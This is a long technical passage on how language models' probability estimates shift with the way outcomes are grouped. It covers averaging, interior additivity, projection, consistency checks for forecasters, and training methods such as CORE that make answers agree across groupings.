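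Partition dependence can also affect estimates of the risk from AI, whether people or models make them. Suppose the evidence supports a 5 percent probability of a catastrophe, and w = 0.3. The linear pull then predicts an answer of 18.5 percent to a yes/no question. For a list of five outcomes, it predicts a total of 9.5 percent for catastrophe if one of the outcomes is a catastrophe and 21.5 percent if three are. This is why estimates made from different lists are not directly comparable.

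### From a probability to an action

A small change in probability matters most when a decision depends on whether the probability crosses a threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets the threshold in its test cases at the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. Suppose the hospital can pay $20,000 for an audit that would prevent any failure from the "other" causes, and a failure costs $100,000. The audit is worth buying if the probability of those causes exceeds 20 percent. The hospital would therefore decline the audit if it used the 14.5 percent estimate from the list of four, but buy it if it used the 24.1 percent estimate from the list of seven. If the evidence is right that the true probability is 10 percent, the $20,000 audit would avert an average loss of $10,000.

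The decision changes only because the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital would decline the audit under both lists, even though the estimates would be just as inconsistent.

In the vision model tests reported in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, merging options changed the smallest model's decision at a threshold of 0.5 for 18.6 percent of the 3,427 merged options, or about 640. Merging usually lowers the probability, so most of these changes are probably from acting to not acting.

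This figure describes the decisions a simple rule would make, not those of a real program. It would be different at another threshold, or if users chose which options to merge, because the researchers merged them at random. Some changes also improve the decision. If neither of two merged options is correct, a model that lowers their total probability from 0.6 to 0.4 has moved toward the right decision, even though merging them is not a good reason to lower it.

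Written confidence clusters on a few values in other models too, as it did in Qwen3.8-27B. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common values made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4 percent of cases, but only 79 percent of those answers were right. A program that accepts answers with confidence above 95 would accept nearly all of Gemini's most common responses but reject the many answers that GPT-5.2 rated at 95, its most common value.

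Changing the scale affects the confidence models report, even when the possible outcomes stay the same. On a scale from 0 to 20, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. When the scale started at 60, their answers stayed clustered near the top. A model that still writes 95 on that scale expresses less confidence, because 95 is only 87.5 percent of the way from 60 to 100. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the answer on the usual scale and reject it on the 60-to-100 scale.

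Format can also directly change which actions models choose. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask a person before acting, put the same 48 questions to models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The formats included a different order of options and an open-ended question, so the result concerns format in general. Models that gave the same answer each time they saw a question also tended to change less between formats, which suggests that some of the variation reflects unstable choices rather than a specific response to the wording.

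### What to disclose with an estimate

Readers can't judge how much the grouping of outcomes affects an estimate unless they know what the grouping was. A reported estimate should therefore include the exact list of outcomes given to the model, in their original order, and state whether the model estimated their probabilities together or separately. For example, "The model gives other causes a probability of 24 percent" omits that the figure is the sum of four entries.

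The report should explain what the catch-all covered, what probability it received, and whether the assessor created or divided it after seeing earlier answers. An assessor who keeps splitting a category until its total looks serious enough could get almost any ranking from a judge with a large w. If there was no catch-all, the report should say so, because the model then had to divide all of its probability among the named outcomes.

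Researchers also need to disclose any rescaling. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks models how groups of people would answer survey questions, such as how much they trust vaccines. It rescales any distribution that does not sum to one and discards invalid responses. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare distributions, but readers cannot tell from the rescaled numbers how far the original totals were from one. Publishing those totals, along with the number of discarded responses, would preserve that information.

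The most useful addition is the spread across several reasonable groupings. The hospital's entry could read "14.5 percent as one category and 24.1 percent as four named causes". The same table should give the spread across repeated requests and paraphrases for comparison. *DelegationBench* similarly recommends that tests of AI agents vary the order of the options and report how much the results differ between formats. For decision models, *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* recommends publishing the partition violation next to accuracy and calibration.

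The record should also include the full prompt, because a summary of the question would probably leave out irrelevant details that can affect the model's coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent after a note saying that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent.

The spread across groupings is not a confidence interval. In the hospital example, it runs from 14.5 to 24.1 percent, which excludes the 10 percent that the evidence supports, because both lists give the other causes too much probability.

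## Checks and corrections that leave the model unchanged

A hospital that gets 14.5 percent from one list of causes and 24.1 percent from another can report both figures, but it needs a single number to decide about the audit. Decision analysts had the same problem with human experts. Their remedies involve changing the questions or processing the answers afterwards, so users can also apply them to commercial models even though they can't change the weights.

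### Averaging over partitions

The simplest remedy is to ask for the same probability under several partitions and average the answers. Under the linear pull toward equal shares, each answer is

p = (1 − w)s + we

where s is the probability that the evidence supports, w is the weight on the equal share, and e is the event's equal share in that partition. Averaging leaves the first term alone and averages the equal shares. With w = 0.3, the judge who divided the week into two, three and seven outcomes gave Sunday 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25. The average is 0.31, close to the 0.30 that the evidence supports.

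Averaging works here because the three equal shares lie on both sides of 0.30. In the hospital example, the equal shares for "other causes" are 25 and 57 percent, both far above the 10 percent that the evidence supports. The average of the two answers is 19.3 percent, still nearly twice what it should be. Averaging makes an estimate depend less on any one list, but it cannot remove an error that all the lists share.

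Two answers from the same judge allow a better correction, because together they reveal w. The hospital's answers differ by 9.6 points and the equal shares by 32.1 points, so w is 9.6/32.1, or 0.3. Solving the formula for s then gives 10 percent from either list:

(14.5 − 0.3 × 25)/0.7 = 10

The calculation assumes that the pull is linear and has the same weight in both lists. Testing this assumption requires an answer from a third list, which should give the same s if the assumption holds. Estimates of w vary so much between questions that an analyst would have to repeat the calculation for each one.

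*Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* concerns a harder case, in which the experts use different lists. If one engineer answers from the short list and another from the long one, the 9.6-point difference may come from the lists or from what each engineer knows about the hospital, and an analyst cannot separate these causes from two answers alone. A language model is easier to study because the analyst can give it the same evidence with each list in separate conversations.

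Experts may also divide the same quantity at different points. Suppose one expert divides next year's inflation at 2 percent and another divides it at 3 percent. Combining their estimates requires three ranges: below 2, 2 to 3, and above 3. The first expert's probability for "above 2" covers two of these ranges, but the answer doesn't show how to split it between them. The analyst must ask the expert or use someone else's proportions.

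### Interior additivity

Clemen and Ulu worked on a correction for people's judgments in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). It rests on a property of the linear model that they call interior additivity. In a yes/no question the equal share is always 1/2, so every answer contains the same extra amount, w/2, and subtracting one answer from another cancels it. If A, B and C exclude each other, the model implies that

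P(A or B) − P(A) = P(B or C) − P(C)

Both sides equal (1 − w)s(B), so B adds the same amount whichever event it joins. The word "interior" means that the rule applies only to events that are neither impossible nor certain. A judge gives an impossible event exactly 0, without the extra w/2, so the increase from an impossible event to B is w/2 larger than (1 − w)s(B).

The following correction uses this rule. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for inflation below 2 percent (A), from 2 to 3 percent (B) and above 3 percent (C). With w = 0.3, a judge who answers yes/no questions gives A 0.50, B 0.36 and C 0.29, which sum to 1.15. The same judge gives "A or B" 0.71 and "B or C" 0.50. The differences are

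- for A: 0.71 − 0.36 = 0.35
- for B: 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21
- for C: 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14

The three values sum to 0.70, which is 1 − w. Dividing each by 0.70 gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the probabilities the evidence supports, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate w separately.

Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support their model, and preliminary evidence that a simple method based on interior additivity reduces partition dependence in people. Results on AI models suggest that the method would be less reliable for them. Jev's average answers imply a w of 0.27 if the analyst uses the questions worded "B or C", but only 0.12 with "not A", so the correction would depend on wording. The problem would be worse with the smallest d3 vision model, which gave "upper left" 0.98 and "upper left or bottom right" 0.31. Subtracting the first from the second gives "bottom right" a probability of −0.67.

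Subtraction also magnifies noise. If each answer has an independent random error of about 2 points, the difference between two answers has an error of about 2.8 points, and dividing by 0.7 raises this to about 4 points. An error that large could easily exceed the probability of a rare event.

### Rescaling and projection

Most users who find that separate answers sum to 1.15 divide each answer by 1.15. The results sum to one, so a reader sees nothing wrong, but they are still biased. The table compares this rescaling with two other ways of treating the same three answers.

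| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Separate yes/no answers | 0.500 | 0.360 | 0.290 | 1.15 |
| Rescaled | 0.435 | 0.313 | 0.252 | 1.00 |
| Projected | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.240 | 1.00 |
| Corrected by interior additivity | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.00 |

The rescaled numbers are the ones that a judge would give in a list of three if w were 0.39. Rescaling has therefore replaced a pull toward 1/2 with a stronger pull toward 1/3. In general, for n outcomes, the weight after rescaling is

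(nw/2) / (1 − w + nw/2)

It is 0.60 with seven outcomes and w = 0.3. The rescaled probabilities come closer to equal shares as an analyst asks about more outcomes separately.

Projection replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared changes. When the outcomes form a partition, it subtracts the same amount from each answer. In the example, it removes the excess of 0.15 by lowering each answer by 0.05. The results are exactly the answers the same judge, with w still at 0.3, would have given in a single list of three. Projection therefore removes the disagreement between the two formats but leaves the list's bias toward equal probabilities.

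Kotawala (2026) shows in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* that if the true probabilities are coherent, projection reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. In the example, the total falls from 0.0117 to 0.0042.

The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so projection can still make an individual estimate worse. A's probability was correct at 0.50, and projection moved it to 0.45. The guarantee also depends on the analyst correctly identifying how the outcomes are logically related. If two outcomes that the analyst treats as exclusive can both happen, their true probabilities may sum to more than one, and projection can make the errors larger.

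Replacing a set of answers with the nearest coherent set can reduce a rare event's probability to zero. If the three answers are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.02, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would make the last one negative, so the nearest coherent set is 0.80, 0.20 and 0. This would remove from a risk assessment a hazard that the judge had given a 2 percent chance. Rescaling would leave it at 1.6 percent.

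### Linked questions as a test of forecasters

Checking for incoherence can also test a forecaster before outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built an automatic system that runs ten such checks. They took some base questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, derived others from news articles, and had GPT-4o write the rest. GPT-4o then turns these into groups of linked questions.

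The additivity check uses three questions, "P", "Q but not P" and "P or Q", and the first two probabilities should sum to the third. Other checks cover negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. The forecaster receives each question separately.

Automatic generation can produce strange questions, such as one about SpaceX's value "given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040". To avoid these, Paleka and colleagues had a model score how relevant two base questions were to each other. They kept the best 200 of 2,000 candidate combinations for each check that needed more than one base question. They used another model call to reject groups of questions that lacked the intended logical relation.

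The word "or" needed separate instructions because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between P and Q. The system's preferred wording is "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?"

The score for a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar's measure counts profit per dollar at fixed prices. Paleka and colleagues instead assume a market maker whose prices move as the trader bets, so that the trader can't repeat a winning bet for unlimited profit. Moving an event's price from p to p′ earns the trader log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The trader chooses the new prices that make the smallest possible profit as large as it can be. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are a and b, that profit is

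−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when a, the forecast that an event will happen, and b, the forecast that it will not, sum to one. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold at which a group fails the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from summing to one, but they give a profit of 0.057. The second pair is the more serious contradiction because the first forecast implies an 11 percent chance that the event will not happen, while the second puts that chance at 1 percent.

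The models, all from 2024 or earlier, failed often. On questions from the forecasting platforms, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 60 percent of additivity checks and 56 percent of paraphrase checks, so much of its incoherence may be ordinary sensitivity to wording or random variation. GPT-4o-mini's additivity failures are harder to explain this way. On the news questions, it failed 75 percent of additivity checks but only 27 percent of paraphrase checks, and its average violation was four times as large on the additivity checks (0.053 against 0.013). The extra noise from the additivity check's third answer probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

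Forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between the average violation over all ten checks and the Brier score was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the additivity check alone, it was 0.20 on the platform questions and 0.63 on the news questions. Violations may therefore help rank models, much as Potash's gap helps flag doubtful answers within one model. Part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both measures.

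### Adjusting the forecasts

The trader's new prices are coherent, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as improved forecasts. If the model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the adjusted forecasts are 0.45 and 0.55.

This does not make a forecaster fully consistent even on the check in question, because each linked question has linked questions of its own. Suppose a question gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. Adjusting the first against the second gives about 0.55, but adjusting the second against the third gives about 0.65. Repeating the adjustment narrows this gap, but using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini.

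They therefore tried only a few checks, all with that model. The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds of adjustment, or four successive adjustments in the last row. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Check used for the adjustment | Violation on that check, before and after | Violation on the additivity check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.053 | 0.185 |
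| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.107 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003; 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues found that each adjustment improved results on the check it used, but they found no reliable improvement on the other checks or in accuracy. Adjusting with the negation check doubled the additivity violation and made the forecasts worse.

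The guarantee for projection covers only the total error, so an individual forecast can still become less accurate. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.9 and the model gives it 0.9, but gives its negation 0.5 instead of 0.1. Projection changes these answers to 0.7 and 0.3. The total squared error halves, from 0.16 to 0.08, but the forecast for the original question is now 20 percentage points too low. If GPT-4o-mini was worse at negated questions, adjusting on negation would have spread those errors to its original forecasts.

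The small gains from the other two checks may have little to do with coherence. Adjusting on paraphrases amounts to averaging the answers to several wordings, and averaging often improves forecasts by cancelling noise.

These results come from one small model, now two years old, and a later test of projection was more favourable. Kotawala applied projection to four newer mid-range models' answers to 1,876 groups of linked questions, drawn from Paleka and colleagues' set and from the prediction market Polymarket. Brier scores improved significantly for negations, "A and B", and partitions. The gain for "A or B" was only 0.0027 and not quite significant (p = 0.07), which Kotawala attributes to a few groups whose recorded outcomes were inconsistent with the assumed logical relationship.

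The two studies measure different things. Kotawala's scores cover every question in a group, so they reflect the total error that projection is guaranteed to reduce. Each group also combined answers from different models, so some of the error that projection corrected came from disagreement between models. The results do not show that adjusting one model's answers improves its forecast for the question the user asked.

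### Systems with several components

Mixing answers in this way imitates a common design in which a program splits a problem among several models or tools and combines their answers. In Kotawala's example, the problem was to predict which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by an American AI startup in 2026. Each of four specialist components received only a yes/no question about its own sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications, or other), and their four probabilities summed to 2.50.

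No component had contradicted itself, because none of them knew that the four sectors formed a partition.

A pull toward 1/2 cannot fully explain this total. If the four underlying probabilities summed to 1, the pull would raise their sum to 1 + w, which is at most 2. The specialists must also have overrated their sectors for some other reason, or started from different evidence.

Kotawala proposes measuring the distance from the assembled answers to the nearest coherent set while the system is running. For a partition of n outcomes, as long as projection makes no answer negative, this distance is

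|sum − 1| / √n

which is about 0.75 for the four sectors. The measure does not require knowing what happened. In the test with four models, between 33 and 94 percent of groups were incoherent, depending on the logical relation, and partitions were the hardest case. Kotawala also proves that making each component coherent guarantees a coherent system only if no logical relation links the questions of different components.

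The measure requires someone to state those relations. A program cannot detect that 2.50 is too much unless it records that the four sectors cover every possibility.

Kotawala tried giving the models retrieved information, telling them about the partition, and having another model combine the answers. None of these could replace the calculation, and each either failed to help or made matters worse. A more dependable alternative is to have every component answer every question, make each component's answers coherent, and average the results across components. The average is then coherent too, but a system with four components needs four times as many answers.

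### Corrections for merged options

Projection can't be applied to a single list from a decision model, because the probabilities already sum to one. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* therefore tests corrections that change how the program asks or processes each question. The table gives the average partition violation and the calibration error, both in percentage points, for two sizes of the d3 vision model, where k is the number of options.

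| Correction | Passes through the model | Partition violation, 0.85 billion | Partition violation, 8.4 billion | Calibration error, 0.85 billion | Calibration error, 8.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Sorting the options | 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Averaging two orders | 2 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
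| One yes/no question per option | k | 11.6 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 11.7 |

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a number called the temperature. Noh and colleagues fitted each model's temperature to 400 training questions and got about 1.3 for both models. This made the smaller model much better calibrated, but lowering confidence on every list does little to bring the lists into agreement.

Sorting the options alphabetically makes the answer independent of the order in which the user lists them, and averaging the estimates from a list and its reverse reduces the effect of order. Neither changes how the model treats a merged option. Both have little effect on the violation, which supports the earlier evidence that order accounts for only a minor part of it in these models.

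Asking one yes/no question per option reduced the violation most, but more than three quarters of it remained. Each prompt included the whole list and a question about whether one option was correct, and the researchers rescaled the "yes" probabilities to sum to one. The method requires a model pass for each option and more than tripled the larger model's calibration error.

The surest correction is to have a program ask only the original question and add the probabilities of the merged option's members, which makes the answers additive by construction. Combined with averaging over three orders, this also raised accuracy from 60.8 to 63.6 percent in the smaller model and from 72.6 to 75.5 percent in the larger one.

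But the program must know which original options a merged option contains. In these tests, a simple text rule recovered the members of all 3,427 options of the form "X or Y". It recovered none when the researchers used other wordings, such as "any of the following". No such rule would work for an option like "left half", which doesn't list its members, or when another program wrote the options and the original list is lost.

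Adding up the members' probabilities also makes the result depend entirely on the original list, which may be the worse one. The hospital's long list overstated "other causes" more than the short one did. On the question about a tennis service line, summing the probabilities of Laya's labels would have replaced a confident, correct category with a wrong one.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve their estimates by making several and averaging them, so a user might ask a model to do the same. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang asked models for five probabilities of the same event, each with a weight. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a local birdwatching club. It answered 2 percent when asked directly, and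 when asked for five estimates it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

Across six model configurations, 11 of 45 preregistered tests confirmed that the format had an effect in either direction. Only one effect exceeded the smallest size of interest, which Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. When GPT-OSS-120B was told that an outcome had happened, it gave that outcome a probability further from 100 percent if it had to write several estimates.

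A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. The longer request that asked for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems with a correct Bayesian answer, and by 2.05 points on questions that framed the same facts in different ways. It also widened the gap between the answers to the different framings by 3.88 points. Once a model had written its estimates and weights, Jhang's choice between a weighted and a plain average changed these figures by less than 0.07 points.

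None of this tests partition dependence directly, but there is little reason to expect a benefit. Five estimates of one event in one reply all use the same partition, because the partition changes only if the user changes the question. If each estimate is pulled toward an equal share by the same amount, their average is too.

Jhang also asked models for the probabilities of three options that covered every possibility. The models gave all three in one reply and did not have to make them sum to one, and Jhang then rescaled the numbers. This reduced the error of the rescaled probabilities in some conditions, but Jhang could not confirm any gain in accuracy.

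## Training models to give the same answer under every grouping

The corrections so far don't change the model's weights, so the error returns whenever a user forgets to apply them. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* also tests whether training can remove the error. Training the smallest d3 vision model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8 to 66.6 percent but made it less coherent, increasing its partition violation from 14.8 to 19.3 points.

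### Why correct labels are not enough

Training on labels minimizes cross-entropy, which for a single question is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct option. The loss for the list A, B, C depends only on p, not on the answer the model would give if someone merged A and B. If A is correct, a model could give A 0.99 in the original list and "A or B" 0.01 in the merged one, and its training loss on the original list would still be close to zero.

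Cross-entropy also favours confident answers, which can widen an existing disagreement between groupings. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but gives "A or B" only 0.4. The partition violation is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If training moves the first three probabilities to 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07, and "A or B" to 0.1, the violation grows to 0.83. Something similar seems to have happened here. The average probability of the model's top option rose from 64 to 86 percent, and the probabilities of merged options it did not choose fell to almost zero.

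Labels do not always increase the violation. It hardly changed at 8.4 billion parameters (15.0 to 14.5), and it fell to 12.0 in the smallest model when Noh and colleagues trained that model on a different data set, A-OKVQA.

Rewarding consistent choices did not help either. Two existing methods, ACRE and PA-GRPO, use reinforcement learning to reward a model for picking the correct option and for picking the same one when the options are reordered. They left the smallest model with violations of 15.9 and 16.0. Their rewards depend on which option the model picks, but a model can pick the same option every time and still give a merged option far too little probability.

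### One target for every grouping

Noh and colleagues' method, CORE, sets a target for the whole distribution. The training set has 2,310 questions. Each step presents a question in two fixed orders and in two regroupings picked at random from several kinds. A regrouping may merge a pair of options, divide the whole list into groups, remove one option, or add an option from an unrelated question.

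All these versions share one target distribution over the original options. To build it, the program averages the untrained model's answers to the two orders and mixes the result with the correct label:

target = 0.3 × label + 0.7 × untrained model's answer

Label smoothing spreads 5 percent of the label's probability evenly over all the options. The target for a merged option is the sum of its members' targets.

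On a question with three options, of which A is correct, the untrained model might give the options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The smoothed label gives them 0.967, 0.017 and 0.017.

| | A | B | C | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, original list | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | |
| Smoothed label | 0.967 | 0.017 | 0.017 | |
| Target | 0.710 | 0.215 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Untrained model, merged list | | | 0.400 | 0.600 |

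In the merged list, the model gives "A or B" 0.600 when the target is 0.925. To correct this, the program draws 16 answers at random from the model's own probabilities and gives each a reward:

reward = log(target probability / model's probability)

Each draw of "A or B" receives a reward of log(0.925/0.600) = 0.43, and each draw of C receives log(0.075/0.400) = −1.67. Training raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards, so probability moves from C to "A or B". The average reward is −0.41 and reaches its maximum of zero only when the model matches the target. In general, the average reward is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's answer to the target.

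Dividing by the model's probability is essential because a reward of log(target) alone would always be higher for "A or B" than for C, and training would push the probability of "A or B" toward 1. Noh and colleagues saw this in pilot runs, where merged options without the correct answer ended up with 3.7 to 5.2 times the total probability of their members.

A model that matched every target would be coherent across all the orders and mergers it trained on. When an option is removed from a list, the new targets only approximately match the rescaled original targets. Without C, the target for A in this example is 0.762, whereas rescaling gives 0.768.

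### Results at five model sizes

The tests used 1,050 other questions from the same seven benchmarks. Accuracy is measured on both the original and regrouped questions, and all figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Parameters | Partition violation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 14.8 → 5.8 | 60.8 → 67.1 | 5.6 → 1.7 |
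| 2.2 billion | 14.3 → 5.7 | 67.9 → 72.8 | 5.6 → 1.6 |
| 4.5 billion | 16.4 → 4.6 | 71.6 → 77.1 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| 8.4 billion | 15.0 → 4.8 | 72.6 → 77.2 | 3.5 → 2.3 |
| 26 billion | 10.2 → 4.1 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 1.7 → 3.2 |

CORE cut the violation by more than half at every model size. Calibration improved clearly in the two smallest models, did not change significantly in the next two, and worsened in the largest, which was the best calibrated of the five before training. In the smallest model, the share of merged options that would lead to a different decision at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percent.

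Sensitivity to order alone would produce about 2.4 of the 5.8 points that remain in that model. The other errors now go in both directions. Among 2,100 merged pairs, the number with an error above 10 points fell from 1,013 to 305. Nearly all of the 1,013 estimates were too low, but 145 of the 305 were too high. On one question about a chart, where the untrained model had been coherent, the trained model gave "1.0 or 0.002" a probability of 0.72, although its separate probabilities for the two values added up to only 0.16.

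Part of CORE's advantage comes simply from training on regrouped questions. To measure how much, Noh and colleagues also trained models with other methods on the same questions. In the table, the "anchor" is a penalty for moving away from the model's answers before this training. All rows are for the smallest model.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Partition violation |
|---|---|---|---|
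| None | 60.8 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Labels, original questions | 66.6 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Labels, with regrouped questions | 69.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| Labels and anchor, original questions | 66.8 | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| Labels and anchor, with regrouped questions | 69.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| CORE | 67.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Both label methods were about 2 points more accurate than CORE when they included regrouped questions. On the original questions alone, CORE raised accuracy from 59.6 to 64.6 percent, while plain label training reached 67.1 percent. A user who never merges options and cares only about accuracy would do better with label training.

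Changing one part of CORE at a time shows that the violation depends on the target, not on the sampling. The violation was again 5.8 when the researchers computed the divergence from the target exactly instead of estimating it from 16 random answers, and it was 5.7 when they used ordinary cross-entropy to the same target.

The share of the label in the target made a large difference. With no label, the violation was 5.5 and accuracy 64.3 percent, so a model can become much more coherent by learning from its own answers. With the label alone, the violation was 11.8 and the calibration error 13.3, even though those targets also agree across groupings. A likely explanation is that label-only training teaches the model to commit to an answer even when it cannot tell which is right, and on new questions it may commit to different answers in different groupings.

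Training with CORE took 29 minutes on one consumer graphics card for the smallest model and 56 minutes on one data-centre chip for the 8.4-billion-parameter model, about twice as long as plain label training. It adds no computation when the model answers a question. The researchers chose the training settings in earlier experiments on the evaluation questions, so the exact results may be somewhat too favourable. The main result does not depend on careful tuning, though, because CORE's violation stayed below that of every other training method when the label's share was 0 or 0.5.

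### New wordings, new questions and other models

During training, CORE always wrote merged options as "X or Y". When the options were instead merged with "one of", "either" or "any of", the trained model's violation was 6.6 to 7.0, less than half the untrained model's. With "X / Y", training reduced the violation only from 17.9 to 11.7. The model seems to have learned something more general than one phrase, but training helps less when no word marks the merger.

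Training on A-OKVQA, which has everyday questions about photographs, lowered the violation on the original benchmarks from 14.8 to 8.3 but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Coherence therefore carried over to new kinds of questions better than accuracy did.

The method also worked on generative vision models that answer with an option's letter. It lowered the violation from 21.7 to 9.6 in the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models and from 23.5 to 10.3 in the larger. Much of that drop came from reduced sensitivity to order. The part of the violation that order would not explain fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in the smaller model and from 9.7 to 3.4 in the larger. Label training on the regrouped questions did nearly as well in the larger model, where the violation was 11.4 and accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

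Every merged option in these experiments lists its members, so the results do not show that CORE would fix the disagreements between categories and labels in Jev and Laya.

### Training forecasters to be consistent

Forecasts are harder to handle because the outcomes of most related questions are never recorded. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, leave the forecaster unchanged and train a second model to reconcile its answers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones, such as the negation, the other outcomes in a partition, or a series of events that each imply the next. GPT-5.1 then searches for news and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. The second model, a smaller open one called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the answers and reasons together and produces a new probability for every question.

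The reasons matter because it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. A candidate who wins by at least 5 percent also wins by at least 1 percent, so at least one forecast is wrong, but projection would set both to 45 percent regardless of which one was wrong.

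Yuan and colleagues trained the second model on a loss with three parts of roughly equal weight. The first is the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, the second is the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, and the third is a consistency penalty. For a partition, this penalty is

(sum of the probabilities − 1)²

It needs no outcomes, so it also applies to the questions that Claude wrote.

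On 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3 percent. The average penalty for partitions fell by 90 percent, from 0.224 to 0.022, which means that a partition's total typically differed from 1 by about 0.15, down from about 0.47.

Further tests suggest that the gains in coherence and accuracy have different sources. The table gives changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The violation measure combines negations and partitions.

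| Version | Brier score | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| No reasons from the forecaster | −2.7% | −82% |
| Ten runs of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

Removing the consistency penalty left much more incoherence but did not significantly change accuracy. Removing the forecaster's reasons eliminated most of the accuracy gain but reduced coherence only a little. Yuan and colleagues argue that these reasons are the key to improving both accuracy and coherence, and that the second model also needs to see related questions. The model in the last row never saw a related question, yet its accuracy improved almost as much (p = 0.78 for the difference), which is evidence that accuracy does not depend on seeing them. Most of the accuracy gain probably comes from learning to weigh the forecaster's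 reasons against known outcomes.

This system also leaves GPT-5.1's own forecasts unchanged. A user must generate about six extra questions for each original one, get a forecast for each, and pass them all to the second model.

Training a model to forecast better can also make its probabilities more consistent, but not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares Qwen3-8B with OpenForecaster-8B, a version trained to forecast with reinforcement learning, on the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues. The trader's guaranteed profit was 15 percent lower overall for OpenForecaster-8B. It fell by 75 percent on the check for "A and B" and by 25 percent on the check that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A or B) + P(A and B), which reduces to additivity when A and B exclude each other. Consistency between a question and its negation got worse.

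Other work aims to train models directly for coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on representation theorems, which state when a set of judgments or choices fits a single set of probabilities. It cites a 2023 finding by Betz and Richardson that language models trained on synthetic data became more coherent through self-training, and a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to add consistency rewards when training forecasters.

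### Can coherence be empty?

If training penalizes only inconsistency, many models can reach zero penalty, and most of them are useless. A model that gives each of four original options 1/4, and any merged pair 1/2, has a partition violation of zero whatever the question is. So does a model that is certain of the same wrong answer under every grouping. A fall in the violation could therefore mean that training has made the model's probabilities more uniform or made it more confident in wrong answers.

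The vague solution is harder to reach than it seems, because the model must treat "A or B" as two options. If it instead gives an equal share to each option it sees, its estimates are still incoherent.

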